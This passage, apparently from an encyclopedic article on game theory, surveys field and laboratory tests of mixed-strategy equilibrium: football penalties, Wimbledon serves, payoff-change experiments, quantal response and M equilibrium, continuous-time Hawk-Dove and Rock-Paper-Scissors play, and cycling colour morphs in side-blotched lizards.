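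Okano's explanation is that two people talking to each other are better at noticing an unprofitable habit. Okano's results are more encouraging for the theory than O'Neill's, but neither group played unpredictably. Psychologists had already found that people who try to produce random sequences alternate too much and avoid long runs.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

Professional athletes spend years learning their game, whereas students in experiments have little time or reason to learn an unfamiliar one. In a penalty kick, the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the moment the kicker strikes the ball, so it is close to a simultaneous game in which the kicker wants to score and the goalkeeper wants to prevent it.

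Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional football. He counted kicks to the centre as kicks to the kicker's natural side, which is the left for a right-footed player. These were the scoring rates:

| | Goalkeeper goes to the other side | Goalkeeper goes to the natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the other side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to the natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

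If these were the payoffs of a single game, kickers in equilibrium would choose their natural side 61% of the time and goalkeepers would go there 58% of the time. The actual figures were 60% and 58%. Palacios-Huerta then tested whether each of the 22 kickers with at least 30 penalties scored at the same rate on both sides. The test rejected equality at the 5% level for two of them, about one more than chance alone would produce. He also found that players' choices did not depend on their earlier ones.

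Each kicker faced many different goalkeepers, so these penalties were not one game played repeatedly. Suppose that one kicker scores 90% of the time on either side and kicks right eight times in ten, and another scores 60% on either side and kicks right twice in ten. Both satisfy the indifference rule, but if they take equally many penalties, their pooled kicks score 84% on the right and 66% on the left. In *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) therefore worked out which predictions still hold when different players' kicks are pooled. One is that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there, and this held in 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. They also tested individual kickers and found only weak evidence against equal scoring rates. Of 27 kickers with at least five penalties, five failed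 the test at the 10% level, against 2.7 expected by chance. With only five kicks, however, the test could detect only a very large difference.

In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) avoided the pooling problem by having junior footballers repeatedly take penalties against the same goalkeepers. The experimental results were consistent with mixed equilibrium, even though the players were not professionals.

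Researchers dispute whether the skill carries over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers played O'Neill's game, and an abstract version of the penalty kick, much as the theory predicts. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tried the same with professional footballers, poker players and bridge players and found little sign that experience transfers to the laboratory. FORRT's *Experientia Docet*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their study as a failed replication. John Wooders re-examined the 2008 data and found that the footballers' frequencies matched the theory on average, but those who used a card too often in the first half of the session tended to use it too little in the second. By that measure, the students in the same experiment came closer to the theory.

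Tennis provides many more observations of the same two people. Mark Walker and Wooders treated each point as a game in which the server serves left or right and the receiver anticipates one side. Among 40 games from ten championship matches, they found only one in which the server's win rate differed significantly between left and right. But the 40 games included only about 3,000 serves in total, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

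Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2016), in *Nash at Wimbledon*, repeated the test for equal win rates on nearly 500,000 serves from 3,172 matches, recorded by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system, using a more sensitive method they devised. Their method has a random element, so they ran it many times and counted how often it rejected equal win rates at the 5% level. It never did so for men's first serves and almost never for men's second serves, but it did so 45% of the time for women's first serves and 16% for women's second serves. Applied to O'Neill's data, with only 5,250 choices, it rejected equality every time.

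By the indifference rule, the receiver makes the server's two sides equally good. In women's matches, the win rates on the two sides were equal when the receiver ranked above the median, and the differences came from matches with lower-ranked receivers. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men have more to lose from such errors because the serve matters more in their game. Male servers win 64% of points and female servers 58%.

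However, both men and women changed the direction of their serves more often than they would have if serving randomly. A receiver who knew this could gain by leaning towards the side the server did not use last time, so even professional play did not quite satisfy the deviation inequality over a whole match. This habit was weaker among higher-ranked men.

### Changing the payoffs without moving the equilibrium

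In a mixed equilibrium, a player's probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs, so changing only the row player's payoffs should not change the row player's mixture. In 2001 Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published ten pairs of experiments, each comparing a game in which people played as predicted with a variant in which they did not. One set used Matching Pennies with payoffs in cents, and people played each version once.

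| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Goeree and Holt changed only X.

| X | Top, in equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, in equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Most row players responded correctly. With X at 320 and 16% of opponents choosing left, top was worth about 85 cents and bottom 74. Only the few column players who still chose left failed the inequality by a wide margin. Nearly all their opponents chose top, so left earned them about 42 cents on average, while right would have earned 78. Top paid row players more than bottom only because some column players made this mistake.

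Another pair of games used the traveller's dilemma. Two people separately claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Each receives the lower of the two claims, and the person who claimed more also pays a penalty of R cents to the person who claimed less. If R is above 1, claiming one cent less than the other person earns more than matching them, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. When R was 180, about 80% of people claimed 180. When R was 5, about 80% claimed 300. If the other person claims 300, undercutting by a cent gains 179 cents in the first case and 4 in the second. Both gains violate the deviation inequality, but people responded very differently to the two amounts.

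### Looser versions of the inequality

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, takes the size of the deviation gain into account. Players are more likely to choose strategies with higher expected payoffs, but sometimes choose worse ones. In its most common form, a player chooses strategy a with probability

p_a = e^(λu_a) / Σ_b e^(λu_b),

where u_a is the expected payoff of a and λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0 every choice is equally likely, and as λ grows without limit, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria. Players still have correct expectations about how often the others choose each strategy. The fixed-point argument in Nash's proof therefore works here too, and since the choice probabilities vary continuously with the payoffs, it needs no special treatment of ties.

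With λ = 0.05 and payoffs in cents, the formula gives 82% top and 22% left when X is 320, and 36% top and 64% left when X is 44. These predictions shift in the right direction for both players, including the row players, whom Nash equilibrium leaves at 50%, but the shift for the row players is too small. For any λ, the predicted share of top stays below 85% when X is 320 and above a third when X is 44, whereas the observed shares were 96% and 8%. One reason may be that the model assumes correct expectations, and people who play once cannot have learned what others do. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok raised a more general problem in 2008. If the modeller may choose any pattern of errors for each strategy, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single game. The theory therefore makes testable predictions only with further restrictions, such as requiring that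 better strategies be more likely.

M equilibrium, by Goeree and Philippos Louis, keeps that rule but drops the formula. It requires that players choose strategies more often the higher their expected payoffs are under their beliefs, and that those beliefs rank the strategies by expected payoff in the same order as the opponents' actual choices do. Beliefs may be wrong and may differ between players, as long as the ranking is right. An M equilibrium is a set of choice profiles instead of a single point.

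In Goeree and Holt's game with X at 320, top is better than bottom when the share of left is above 12.5%, and right is better than left when the share of top is above 50%. The M equilibrium is therefore the set of profiles with top above 50% and left between 12.5% and 50%. With X at 44, it is the set with top below 50% and left between 50% and 91%. The observed choices fall inside the predicted set in both games. Each set covers only about a fifth of all possible profiles, so the choices could easily have fallen outside it. In each game, the Nash equilibrium is a corner of the set, where the row player is indifferent between top and bottom.

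M equilibrium is also stable in another sense, since a profile in the interior of the set remains an M equilibrium after any small enough change in the payoffs, because the strict rankings stay the same. Nash's mixed equilibrium does not have this property, since a slight change in one player's payoffs requires the other player to use different probabilities. However, M equilibrium does not predict which point of the set people will choose, so someone who needs an exact frequency has to add assumptions.

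### Hawks and doves in continuous time

To test whether play settles where models of adjustment predict, experimenters need people to keep adjusting. In 2011, Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman had people play Hawk–Dove at computers in periods of 120 seconds. Players could switch between hawk and dove at any time and earned money continuously according to the current mix of strategies. In one treatment everyone belonged to a single population, and in the other each player's payoffs depended only on a second population.

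Both treatments used the same people and the same payoff table, and the symmetric mixed equilibrium was a Nash equilibrium in both. Under the replicator dynamics, it is an attractor for a single population but a saddle for two. In the experiment, play by a single population converged closely to the mixed equilibrium, while play by two populations moved clearly towards an equilibrium in which one group plays hawk and the other dove. The deviation inequality at the mixed equilibrium is the same in both treatments, so the result is good evidence that stability theory adds something to the Nash condition.

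Volker Benndorf, Ismael Martínez-Martínez and Hans-Theo Normann tested the cases in between in 2016. In their setup, a share κ of each player's payoff comes from interacting with the other population and the rest from interacting with the player's own. If both populations start at the mixed equilibrium and one becomes slightly more hawkish while the other becomes equally less so, the first meets more hawks in its own population and fewer in the other. When κ is below ½, the effect within the population is larger and both populations return to the mixed equilibrium, but when κ is above ½, they move apart. If the mixed equilibrium is not half hawks and half doves, there is also a range of κ just above ½ in which one population uses a single strategy while the other continues to mix. Their continuous-time experiment largely confirmed these predictions.

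### Cycles in Rock–Paper–Scissors

In 2014 Timothy Cason, Friedman and Ed Hopkins compared stable and unstable versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors. Play should spiral towards the mixed equilibrium in the stable version and away from it in the unstable one. Participants played in continuous time in groups of eight, each against the group's average choice. An on-screen coloured map showed which mixtures were earning the most at that moment.

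When people could change their mixture only gradually, the groups moved in clear cycles, in the direction that the learning models predict. When they could change it instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. In control sessions, where people chose simultaneously in separate rounds, cycles were weak or absent. That format could be why earlier experiments found little movement around the equilibrium.

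Groups with the unstable payoffs made wider cycles, as predicted, but groups with the stable payoffs also kept cycling when they should have spiralled in to the equilibrium. This is probably because each group had only eight people, so one person trying a different strategy noticeably moved the average and disturbed the group again before it had recovered. Average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium in all versions. The average position along the cycle that people would follow if they always moved towards the current best reply captured some regularities that the equilibrium missed.

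In 2015, Moshe Hoffman, Sigrid Suetens, Uri Gneezy and Martin Nowak published experiments on three versions of rock-paper-scissors. Playing each move with equal probability was the only Nash equilibrium in every version, so Nash equilibrium alone predicted the same behaviour in all three. But this equal mixture was an evolutionarily stable strategy in only some of them, and behaviour was far from it in the version where it was evolutionarily unstable.

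### Lizards with three strategies

In the side-blotched lizard of California, a male's throat colour is associated with his mating strategy. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males have no territory, look like females and sneak into other males' territories. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed one population from 1990 to 1995 and mapped which males had access to which females to estimate each type's payoff.

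Each colour, when rare, did better than one of the others. Orange males take females from blue ones, yellow males slip past orange ones, which have too many females to guard, and blue males keep yellow ones away. The most common colour changed accordingly, from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue. Unlike the laboratory studies, this study did not start from a payoff table, so the agreement between the measured payoffs and the order of the colours supports both.

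Six years covered only about one cycle, too short to tell whether the swings were growing, shrinking or staying the same size. This matters in a finite population because a wide enough swing can eliminate a colour. In 2010 Ammon Corl and colleagues reported that several populations of the species had lost the yellow males. A population without them is no longer playing Rock–Paper–Scissors, and it cannot regain all three colours unless yellow males arrive from elsewhere or a mutation produces them again.
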